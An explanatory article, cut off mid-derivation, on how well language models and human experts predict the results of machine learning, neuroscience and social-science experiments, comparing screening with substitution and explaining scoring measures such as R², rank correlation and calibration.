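# Predicting the results of experiments so that research need not wait for them

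## What does it mean to predict an experiment instead of running it?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of having a programmer write it by hand. The adjustable program is called a model, and adjusting it is called training. A language model trains by repeatedly guessing the next word in a large body of text, and each error slightly changes its internal numbers, called parameters. For most design choices, researchers have no theory that predicts how good the finished model will be, so they train it and then evaluate it by testing it on material it has not seen.

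Much of the field's knowledge therefore comes from experiments. In an ordinary experiment, researchers take a working system with a known score, change one thing, train and evaluate the new version, and compare the two scores. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The starting system was a simple text classifier with a log loss of 0.432. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a model puts less probability on the right answer, so lower is better. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two classifiers' predictions. After training, the log loss was 0.361.

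Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, describes improving a model as a loop: pick a goal for the next round, design and run the experiments, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change. The rule is to ask one question at a time, because someone who tests several ideas at once may be unable to separate their effects. But one question can take many training runs. Suppose a team wants to know whether a network with more layers does better. The best learning rate (roughly, how far each error moves the parameters) usually depends on the number of layers, so the team has to tune it separately for each depth to make a fair comparison.

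Luck also affects the result. A training run involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, and the seed is the number that fixes those choices. Changing only the seed usually moves the score a little. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well people and models design experiments, the strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between seeds, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that.

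### Why the next step waits

Bansal and colleagues stopped any run that reached 15 minutes, but training a language model takes longer. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one run of a model with 486 million parameters, small by current standards, at about 45 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that does most such training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on 2,653 experiments that used 171,862 GPU-hours in total, or about 65 each. The 149 that trained a model to write code by trial and error averaged about 400.

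GPU-hours measure the total computing time an experiment uses across all its GPUs, so they can exceed its wall-clock time, which is how long researchers wait for the result. If eight GPUs split Lin and colleagues' 45 GPU-hours of work perfectly, they would finish in under six hours but still use 45 GPU-hours.

Some experiments can run in parallel. A team that wants to try five learning rates can start all five at once, because none depends on the others' results. But an experiment whose design depends on which learning rate worked best is a serial step, meaning it cannot begin until somebody knows, or assumes, the earlier result. Jaffe and Sherburn built their benchmark around serial steps. Each participant had a single chip and ran one experiment at a time, up to 40 hours of computing. They point out that extra time and extra chips are not interchangeable here. More hours let a researcher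 run more rounds of experiments, each informed by the last result, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

The share of a researcher's week spent waiting has probably changed. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work. They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results in which ideas came quickly but coding and debugging were slow. AI agents now write and run much of that code, and Bansal and colleagues identify slow training as the constraint. The success rate can also be low. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements. The other 680 runs matter little at four minutes each, but at 400 GPU-hours each they would take 272,000 GPU-hours.

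Faster thinking by people or machines does not shorten a training run, but better prediction might make some runs unnecessary. How fast AI research could go is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how many runs prediction could replace.

### Screening and substitution

Suppose a team has sixteen proposed changes to a model, and testing each one would occupy one chip for one day. The team could use a good forecaster in two quite different ways.

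The team could screen the sixteen changes by asking the forecaster to pick the three most promising, then run only those. With each run taking one chip for a day, this reduces the compute from sixteen chip-days to three. A team with sixteen chips would still wait a day, because it could have run all sixteen changes at once. A team with only three chips would wait one day instead of six. But screening can't make the wait shorter than one run, and research comes in rounds. Wang and colleagues tested forecasters on picking three changes out of sixteen, first once and then over eight successive rounds. Over those eight rounds, a team working this way would make 24 runs instead of 128, but it would still have to wait for results eight times.

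The team could also use substitution, which means accepting a prediction of what one of the changes would do and starting on the next design today as though the run had finished. If each run takes a day and five designs each build on the one before, running them all takes five days. Screening out weak alternatives at each stage doesn't shorten this. Accepting predictions for the first four stages and running only the last reduces it to one day.

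When a prediction replaces an experiment, there is no real result to check it against. If a forecaster used for screening picks a bad candidate, the real run exposes the mistake within the day, and one good pick among the three may be enough. (Wang and colleagues score screening by regret, the gain a team loses when its picks miss the best candidate.) If a prediction used as a substitute is wrong, the next design starts from a false premise and nobody knows. So a forecaster can be good enough for screening but not for substitution. Bansal and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion about the language models they tested, which they consider useful for deciding which ideas to run first but not yet a replacement for running them.

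Some systems predict the results of some experiments and run the rest. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a machine learning program and predict what it would print, including error messages and the final score. They observe that ranking candidates can reduce the total time spent running programs but doesn't shorten each run. Their system therefore also skips some runs. When the model's confidence in its prediction passes a threshold, the system uses the predicted output to guide the next revision instead of running the program. On seventeen small competition tasks, this cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40%. Prediction replaced runs only at intermediate steps, because the final entry needed a verified score. Any program with a new best predicted score was therefore run, whatever the model's confidence.

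Lin and colleagues replaced experiments with predictions for a different reason. They wanted to train a language model to propose better experiments by rewarding each proposal according to the improvement it produced. They estimated that a typical training set-up would need 25,600 scored proposals, which at 45 GPU-hours each would take more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They therefore used a second language model's predicted gains as the reward. Without correction, this training drifts towards proposals that the predictor overrates, so they periodically ran some of the proposals it rated highest and added the measured results to the records it predicts from.

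### What a forecaster can predict, and how to score it

"Predicting the result" can mean several tasks of very different difficulty. An invented example with four changes shows the usual measures. The numbers are points gained on a test.

| Change | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +5 |
| B | +2 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −5 |

The easiest task is usually to predict which of two options will do better. Four changes make six pairs, and this forecaster orders all of them correctly except A and B. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore five out of six, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

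The next kind of prediction is the direction of a change, meaning whether it will help or hurt. The forecaster gets all four right. Predicting direction is also a choice between two options, the changed system and the unchanged one, but many changes barely move the score. Bansal and colleagues found that a large share of their ideas had effects so small that the sign might depend on how the data were split into training and test sets. When they left those ideas out, all five of the language models they tested were more accurate.

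Putting a long list in order is harder because every item must be placed relative to all the others. Rank correlation measures the agreement between the predicted and the actual order, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). For *n* items, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between an item's predicted and actual ranks. Here A and B have swapped places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The score is high, but the forecaster ranked B first, so a team that could run only one experiment would have gained 1 point from B instead of 5 from A. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a good overall ranking does not guarantee that the few best candidates are ranked at the top.

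Predicting the size of a change is more demanding still. The usual measure is R², which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in results that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. Both columns of the table average zero, which simplifies the calculation. Multiplying each prediction by its result and adding the products gives 5 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 18. The two columns' sums of squares are 10 and 52, so R² is 18² / (10 × 52) = 324/520, or 0.62.

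Doubling every prediction in the table would leave R² at 0.62, because R² measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Bansal and colleagues therefore report the slope too. In the table, predictions rise by only about 0.35 points for each point of measured gain, so this forecaster badly underestimates large effects while getting every direction right. Their real results show a similar gap between accuracy on direction and accuracy on size. The best model they tested predicted the direction correctly for 82% of ideas, with an R² of 0.49.

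Whether an R² of 0.49 is good depends on the use. Bansal and colleagues show that, under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves on average the square root of R² times the gain of the best idea on the list, with both gains measured from the average idea. An R² of 0.49 therefore gives 70% of the best available gain, which is good for screening ideas. But if a team wants to use the prediction in place of a measurement, about half the variation is still unexplained.

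A single number is an incomplete prediction, because the same change run twice with different seeds can give two different scores. Wang and colleagues therefore define an experiment's outcome as a distribution, meaning the possible results and their probabilities, and ask their forecasters only for its median. A fuller forecast would give a range, such as an 80% chance that the gain lies between 1 and 4 points. Forecasts like this can be tested for calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. Of fifty forecasts made at 80%, about forty should come true; if thirty do, the forecaster is overconfident. Good calibration doesn't guarantee skill, since someone who answers "50%" to every question about which of two options will win, with the options listed in random order, is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. Calibration still matters a great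 deal when predictions replace runs, because a team has to decide which predictions to accept based on how likely each is to be wrong and how serious an error would be.

The hardest case is an outcome that nobody thought to ask about. None of these measures covers it, because there is no prediction to compare with the result. Google's guide advises researchers to look beyond the original question whenever a batch of runs finishes, and to check the shape of the training curves, whether the best setting is at the edge of the range they searched, and how many runs failed outright. A large share of failures can point to a bug in the training code. A team that accepted a predicted score instead has no failed runs to count, so it would not find the bug this way.

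## How well do experts and language models predict results in neuroscience and the social sciences?

An economist who recommends an incentive scheme is in effect predicting the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how well academic experts make such predictions. Online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses, and each worker was randomly assigned one incentive. Some earned money at various rates, some earned it for a charity, and some got only a psychological nudge, such as being told how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 experts the results of three simple pay schemes, so they knew what a normal score looked like, and asked them to forecast the average score under 15 other treatments.

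Scores were around 2,000 points. A single expert's forecast missed the true average score by about 169 points. The average of all the experts' forecasts missed by about 94 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

This happens because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose the true score is 2,000 and three experts predict 1,800, 2,100 and 2,250. Their average, 2,050, is off by 50 points, while the closest of the three is off by 100. In general, the squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Here that is 37,500 − 35,000 = 2,500, or 50². For a given level of individual error, averaging helps more when the experts disagree more. Averaging doesn't reduce an error they all share. If all three had guessed 100 points too high, their average would also be 100 points too high.

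Experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience with this kind of experiment did not correlate with the accuracy of their forecasts. Experts had smaller errors than students and other non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which matters most for screening. DellaVigna and Pope could also use measures such as effort and accuracy on other treatments to identify non-experts who would forecast better than the experts.

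Experts were worse at predicting whether an old result would hold in a new setting, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to skip an experiment. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) repeated the effort experiment and checked how much its results changed with the participants' demographics, the task and the way of measuring output. The results replicated almost perfectly and were the same across demographic groups, which the experts had not expected. Assuming that nothing would change predicted the outcome very well, and the expert forecasts added little.

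### Betting on which findings will replicate

A replication repeats a published study, usually with more participants, to see whether the result appears again. In one respect, a replication is easier to forecast than a new experiment, because the forecaster already has the original result and only has to judge whether to believe it.

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, let researchers bet on replications of psychology studies. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid out only if a particular replication succeeded. If a contract that pays one dollar on success trades at 70 cents, the price implies a roughly 70% chance of success. Final prices were on the right side of 50% for 29 of 41 replications, or 71%. The same people had also answered a survey before trading, and their averaged answers were right for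 58%. Always predicting failure would have been right about 60% of the time, because well under half of the replications succeeded. The market beat that baseline by about ten points, and the survey did not beat it.

Forecasters did better in Colin Camerer and colleagues' *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (2018). The team repeated 21 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 13 of them. Effects in the replications were on average about half as large as the original ones. The rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.84 for the market's prices and 0.76 for the survey. The sample is small, but researchers evidently could tell many of the findings that would replicate from those that would not, without new data.

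Failures to replicate also occur outside psychology. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, describes a project in which success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. This makes tests that treat published results as the right answers harder to interpret, since a forecaster may score well by predicting a published finding that is wrong.

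### The BrainBench test

BrainBench is the best-known comparison of language models with scientists at predicting results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built it from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. An abstract is a paper's summary, which normally gives the background, the method and then the results. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and method but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases" wherever the sense required it. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the published one, so guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

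Luo and colleagues fed each version to a model separately and measured its perplexity, instead of having the model answer a question in words. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. For a text of *t* words (strictly, word fragments), it is exp[−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*ᵢ], where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th word given the words before it. A model that gave every word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

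Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on 200 pairs of abstracts, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues counted only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the abstract. The models were modest even by the standards of 2024, and some with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens (word fragments) of neuroscience papers raised one model's score by 3 points.

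The human score probably underestimates how well neuroscientists could do. The participants averaged ten years' experience in neuroscience, but Luo and colleagues list 69 of the 171 as doctoral or predoctoral students. Each person judged nine abstracts from across the field, six of them from the main set of 200, and could not look anything up. The study also compared the models with individuals, not groups. If neuroscientists' errors cancel out as the economists' did, a panel voting on each abstract would score above 63%.

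People and models also found different abstracts difficult. The rank correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and people, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. A person may therefore catch some of the mistakes that a second model would mostly repeat. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested this on 100 further pairs written by the language model GPT-4, and found that adding human judgments improved on the models alone, even though the people were clearly less accurate.

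### Is choosing between two abstracts the same as forecasting?

BrainBench narrows the possible results to two, each presented in a finished abstract. A scientist planning an experiment starts with a question and a method, and has to think of the possible results before judging which is likely. An 81% score on BrainBench could therefore go with a much lower chance of predicting the result without being given options.

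A more awkward difference from real forecasting is that researchers write an abstract after they know their results. They choose which background to mention, and which part of the method to stress, with the finding in mind. BrainBench keeps the background and method the same in the real and altered versions of an abstract, so they may contain hints that no forecaster could have had before the experiment. For example, an abstract that opens by discussing how a brain region suppresses fear probably won't go on to report that the region increases it.

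Luo and colleagues tested where the models' success came from. When they showed the models only the sentences containing the altered results, accuracy fell sharply. This counts against the simplest explanation, that altered sentences just read less naturally. They conclude that the models were combining the results with information about background and method. That is a fair reading, but accuracy would also fall sharply if the models had been relying on hints in the background that were written with hindsight. Accuracy also fell when sentences were replaced with others from the same subfield, and both explanations fit that result too.

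A model can also do well on BrainBench without reasoning from method to result as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) tested models trained on scientific text with its order reversed, and they too excelled on the benchmark. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A forecaster can be useful without thinking like a person, but when an experiment is really new, patterns in how neuroscientists write may be less reliable than knowledge of how brains work.

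Memorisation is a separate worry, and the checks for it are better. Most of the models' training data ended in 2022, before the abstracts appeared, though early versions of some papers could have been online by then. If a model predicts a text well but an ordinary compression program cannot shorten it much, that suggests the model has seen the text before. Luo and colleagues found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though they should have if early drafts had leaked into their training data.

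In the most convincing check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints (papers posted before a journal accepts them) and every BrainBench item. A model with 124 million parameters scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. Memorised abstracts cannot explain either score. They could still account for part of the gap between 72% and the other models' 81%, although those models' larger size is a likelier reason.

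BrainBench is good evidence that many neuroscience results are partly predictable from the literature. It would support using models to flag surprising findings or to help choose between studies. It gives much less support to replacing experiments with predictions, because it doesn't test whether models can predict a result from the plan alone, and because one wrong answer in five is a lot when no experiment will follow.

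### Simulating the people in a survey experiment

Survey experiments let social scientists test a model under conditions closer to real forecasting. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text, and ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. Participants see only text, so a language model can read the same material before researchers collect any answers.

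Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer used this method in a 2026 *Nature* study. They gathered 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The experimenters had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. The team gave GPT-4 the text from each experiment and a profile of an invented participant, and the model estimated how that person would answer. The profile included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. The team then averaged the answers of many invented people in each group and took the difference between two groups' averages as the predicted effect.

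Predicted and actual effects correlated strongly, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects. The journal version also found high correlations among studies that had not appeared anywhere by GPT-4's training cutoff, which addresses the memorisation objection more directly than BrainBench could. GPT-4 was also given the experiment's materials rather than an abstract, so its input was less likely to reflect hindsight. Models whose parameters anyone can download also did well.

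However, Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size. Human forecasters also overestimated them, according to taz, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. Part of the cause may be that people and models both learn from the published literature, where effects are often inflated, as the replications of 2018 showed.

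Overestimating effect sizes causes practical problems even when the predictions rank the treatments well. If a researcher plans a study around a predicted effect of 4 points and the true effect is 2, she needs four times as many participants as she recruited, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Halving all of GPT-4's predictions would make them accurate on average, but researchers know to do this only because the experiments have already been run.

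*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model. On this study, models improved from almost no skill to expert level in one generation, so results from older models can quickly become outdated.

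Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, moved from surveys to experiments on behaviour in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer*, a review of this literature, gives their accuracy as about 78% over 276 experiments. It also reports that Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the overall difference a treatment makes, such as a message raising donations. An interaction is a difference in that effect between conditions, such as the message working on strangers but not on friends. Many theories depend on interactions. Similarly, the economists forecasting the effort experiment could predict roughly what an incentive would do but not how its effect would vary with the setting.

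### How a high correlation can hide poor predictions

A correlation of 0.85 across hundreds of effects can still leave the direction of a single effect uncertain. It corresponds to an R² of only about 0.72, so even after correcting predictions that exaggerate effect sizes, the typical error is √(1 − 0.72), or 53%, of the original spread of effects. Suppose treatment effects in some field typically vary by 4 percentage points around their average. The corrected predictions typically miss by about 2.1 points. If the prediction for one treatment is +2, the true effect could easily be zero or +4, and if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-six chance that the treatment does harm.

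Pooling different studies can hide a worse problem. Here is an invented case with two studies of three treatments each.

| Study | Treatment | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | C | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | D | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | E | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | F | 13 | 11 |

The correlation across all six treatments is 0.95, but within each study the forecaster ranks the treatments in exactly the reverse order. It correctly predicts that people are easily influenced on the second study's topic, but not which message influences them most. A researcher who has already chosen her topic and wants the best of three messages would do better to pick one at random.

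This example shows why a correlation over an archive does not measure how well a model will screen the options in one project. GPT-4's real predictions were surely not as bad as those in the example, and Bickley reads the *Nature* study as showing that the model was often good at ranking treatments. Bansal and colleagues give a rule for how much of the best available gain a researcher gets by choosing the top-ranked idea. The rule holds only if the correlation comes from the same sort of list as the one the researcher has to choose from.

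Megastudies come closer to that situation because they test many treatments side by side in one large experiment, so differences in topic and method matter less. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, and the model's correlations were lower there. They were still comparable to those of pooled experts, which suggests that picking the best of many similar treatments is hard for both. Megastudies may also be harder to predict because many measure what people do in the field, not just what they say in a survey.

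The *Nature* study found ways to use such imperfect forecasts, mostly for screening. It tested the model as a cheap substitute for a pilot study and as a way to choose which treatments to try and spot findings that need replication. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, as was also the case on BrainBench.

### Replacing the participants altogether

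Some pollsters and market researchers would like to go further and substitute models for human respondents. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested this idea with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-4. Pew built simulated versions of real members of its survey panel and compared their answers with those the real panel gave at about the same time. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions.

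Some of the largest errors concerned recent events. In the real survey, 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 3% of simulated adults. Simulated approval of Donald Trump's performance as president was 46%, compared with 34% in the real survey, even though there was plenty of earlier polling on that question. Pew Research Center also found the errors hard to predict. For example, the model somewhat overestimated how many people worried about the cost of healthcare and greatly underestimated how many worried about the price of electricity.

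These failures are consistent with the *Nature* study, because Pew measured what people think, while the survey experiments measured how much a text changes what people think. If a model overstates support for a policy by 12 points both among those who read a message and among those who didn't, the errors cancel and the predicted effect of the message is right. A model can therefore predict treatment effects well and opinion polls poorly. It can also predict individuals' views poorly. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which "digital twins", models given detailed information about particular people, did not reproduce those people's views.

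Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data. Newer models may do better, but experiments with unfamiliar outcomes are often the ones most worth running, and a forecaster that has learned from past studies has the least relevant evidence for predicting them. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process if researchers replace experiments with simulations anyway. Simulated results would enter the literature, and later models would learn from them and produce more. Researchers would then have fewer chances to catch published errors using real data.

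In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones. One answer is to keep some real participants and use the model to learn more from their responses. Van Loon and Kanopka, who consider simulated responses unreliable on their own, study this approach in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

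In a simple version, a pollster has the model predict the answers of a very large sample, and 46% of the predicted answers are "approve". She also interviews 500 of those people. The model predicted 45% approval in this group, but only 34% approve, so she subtracts 11 points from 46% and reports 35%. This correction removes the model's bias, whatever its size. The better the model predicts individual answers, the fewer interviews she needs. If predictions and answers correlate at 0.5, the best version of this method reduces the variance of her estimate by 0.5², or a quarter, so her 500 interviews give as precise an estimate as about 667 would without the model. If they don't correlate at all, she saves no interviews, and in either case she still has to wait for the interviews she does.

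## How well can language models predict machine learning experiments?

Machine learning experiments are well suited to forecasting by language models because the model can read the whole method, as code or a description of it, and the result is usually a single score. Researchers have tested models on tasks ranging from choosing the better of two published ideas to predicting the exact score of a run.

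### Choosing the better of two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked forecasters to read summaries of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and pick the one that did better on a set of benchmarks. The methods and results came from conference papers, but the summaries left out the results, so the test is closer than BrainBench to the choice a researcher faces.

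They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and connected it to an agent that searches for related papers. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, the test set had 1,585 human-checked pairs, all from after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The system picked the better idea in 77% of them. Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same search agent.

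Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The experts scored 48.9% (22 pairs), about what guessing would give, and the system scored 64.4% (29 pairs). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60% (27 pairs), although choosing the best performers after the fact inflates their score. With only 45 pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the size of its lead is very uncertain.

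A model can predict which idea will work better without understanding why, for instance by preferring whichever sounds more complicated. To look for such shortcuts, the team showed a language model small samples of the ideas that their system had preferred and rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. After 500 rounds and some filtering, they had 289 possible shortcuts. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the better idea had the feature and 68.5% of the time when it didn't. For 34 of the shortcuts, including preferences for complex and specialised ideas, accuracy fell below 62% when the better idea lacked the feature. So no single shortcut explains the system's success, but it does seem to rely on some of them, and the team acknowledges that it may rely on others.

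Published papers are also a selective source. A paper's own method usually beats the older one it is compared with, because otherwise there would have been less to publish. Unpublished ideas avoid this problem, but somebody has to carry them out before anyone can score a prediction. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, which took each of them over 100 hours.

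Wen and colleagues had 33 results of this kind, each comparing a new way of prompting a language model with an existing baseline. Their system predicted 21 of them correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If most of the new methods failed, always picking the baseline would also have scored above 50%. This is the most realistic part of the study, but it's too small to show whether the 77% would also apply outside published work.

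### One benchmark at a time

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas did better on a particular benchmark. They specified the benchmark because an idea can do better on most benchmarks and still do worse on the one a team cares about. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on each benchmark until it shut down, and kept 869 for testing. After training on the other pairs, Qwen3, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 77.1% of the test pairs. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, chose correctly in 61.1% without such training.

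Both scores are further above guessing than they look. Mule and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. Guessing scores 25% under this rule. The rule also gives no credit when a model changes its answer with the order, although one of its two answers is right. Ordinary accuracy would give half credit for those pairs. The trained models gave consistent answers for over 85% of pairs, so Qwen3's ordinary accuracy is between its strict score of 77% and about 85%.

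The main test leaves out pairs of ideas with similar results. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores were roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart, based on the spread of scores on that benchmark. Qwen3 got 71% right when the gap was about one standard deviation and 86% when it was about two. Many real choices are between ideas with more similar results, and accuracy on those would presumably be lower.

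A bigger weakness is that the training and test pairs cover the same years. No idea appears in both sets, but the model could learn from later results before judging an earlier idea, which a real forecaster cannot do. It could also learn which kinds of method did well on a benchmark and use that to judge other methods on the same benchmark.

Mule and colleagues tested models on 705 pairs from 2024 or later, in fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The drop could come from the later dates, the unfamiliar fields or the inclusion of pairs with close results, since all three changed at once.

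The same model scored 67.5% on a set of pairs from Wen and colleagues. GPT-4.1 with the search agent had scored 51.4% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version had scored 77%, though on a slightly different set. The researchers had trained the 67.5% model to explain its choices, and the explanations became superficial as training went on. It sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. Newer methods often score higher on a benchmark, so a model can gain accuracy by favoring the idea that seems newer, even if it has learned nothing about why methods work. This shortcut would not help a team choose between two equally new ideas.

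### Predicting how much a change will help

Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments instead of collecting published ones. They chose eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given data set, and started each from a program that would have finished near the middle of the rankings. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed and coded four changes to each program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. That made 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. The researchers dropped ideas with a failed run or a missing prediction, which left 269.

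Five models then predicted the score after each change. Their input was the task, the current program and its score, the proposed idea and the new code. Because the tasks use different scoring scales, the researchers divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the measured changes on that task. The last column of the table uses the √R² rule to calculate the share of the best idea's gain that a team would get, on average, from the model's top choice.

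| Model | R² | Right direction | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on classifying leaves. These figures are rough, because with about 34 ideas per task, a few large changes can move R² a lot. Still, a team can't assume that a model that predicts well on one project will predict well on the next.

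Some predictions were very accurate. One task was to predict whether a request for free pizza on an online forum succeeded, and Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column with the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, close to the actual gain of 2.75, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.54. The column presumably reveals the answer, since only a successful request has a giver, and a careful reader could work that out without training anything. On a task about dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the penalty on large parameters in part of the program. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29 standard deviations, but the change produced a gain of 1.00. The effect of this change depends on how training responds to the penalty, which is much harder to work out from the code.

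Reasoning longer before answering raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 but barely changed the scores of the two weakest models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Hiding the new code made the three strongest models' predictions less accurate. In a separate experiment, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result whichever model wrote the code. A short description of an idea therefore usually determines most of its outcome. Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments can also improve predictions, but Bansal's forecasters had none.

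The mix of ideas probably made the test easier than real research. Bansal and colleagues told the models to aim for a worse score with half of their ideas, though each had to be a change that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. In a real project, somebody expects every idea on the list to help, so the outcomes probably vary less and leave less to predict. Suppose that leaving out the intentionally bad ideas halved the variation that Opus 5.5 can predict and left the rest unchanged. Its R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.32. (The models were not always good at aiming, either. Of the ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's did so but only 52% of Kimi K3's.)

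The test may also understate the forecasters' skill. Each idea was run only once, so some of what Opus 5.5 failed to predict may have been due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how high a perfect forecaster would have scored.

### Why the top choice gets √R² of the best gain

The last column of the table follows from a short argument. Call the predicted gain *X* and the measured gain *Y*, both measured from their averages, with standard deviations *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ and a positive correlation *r*. R² is the square of *r*. Assume that *X* and *Y* follow a joint bell curve, known as a bivariate normal distribution. Then the average measured gain of ideas with a predicted gain of *x* is

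*r* × *s*ᵧ × (*x*/*s*ₓ).

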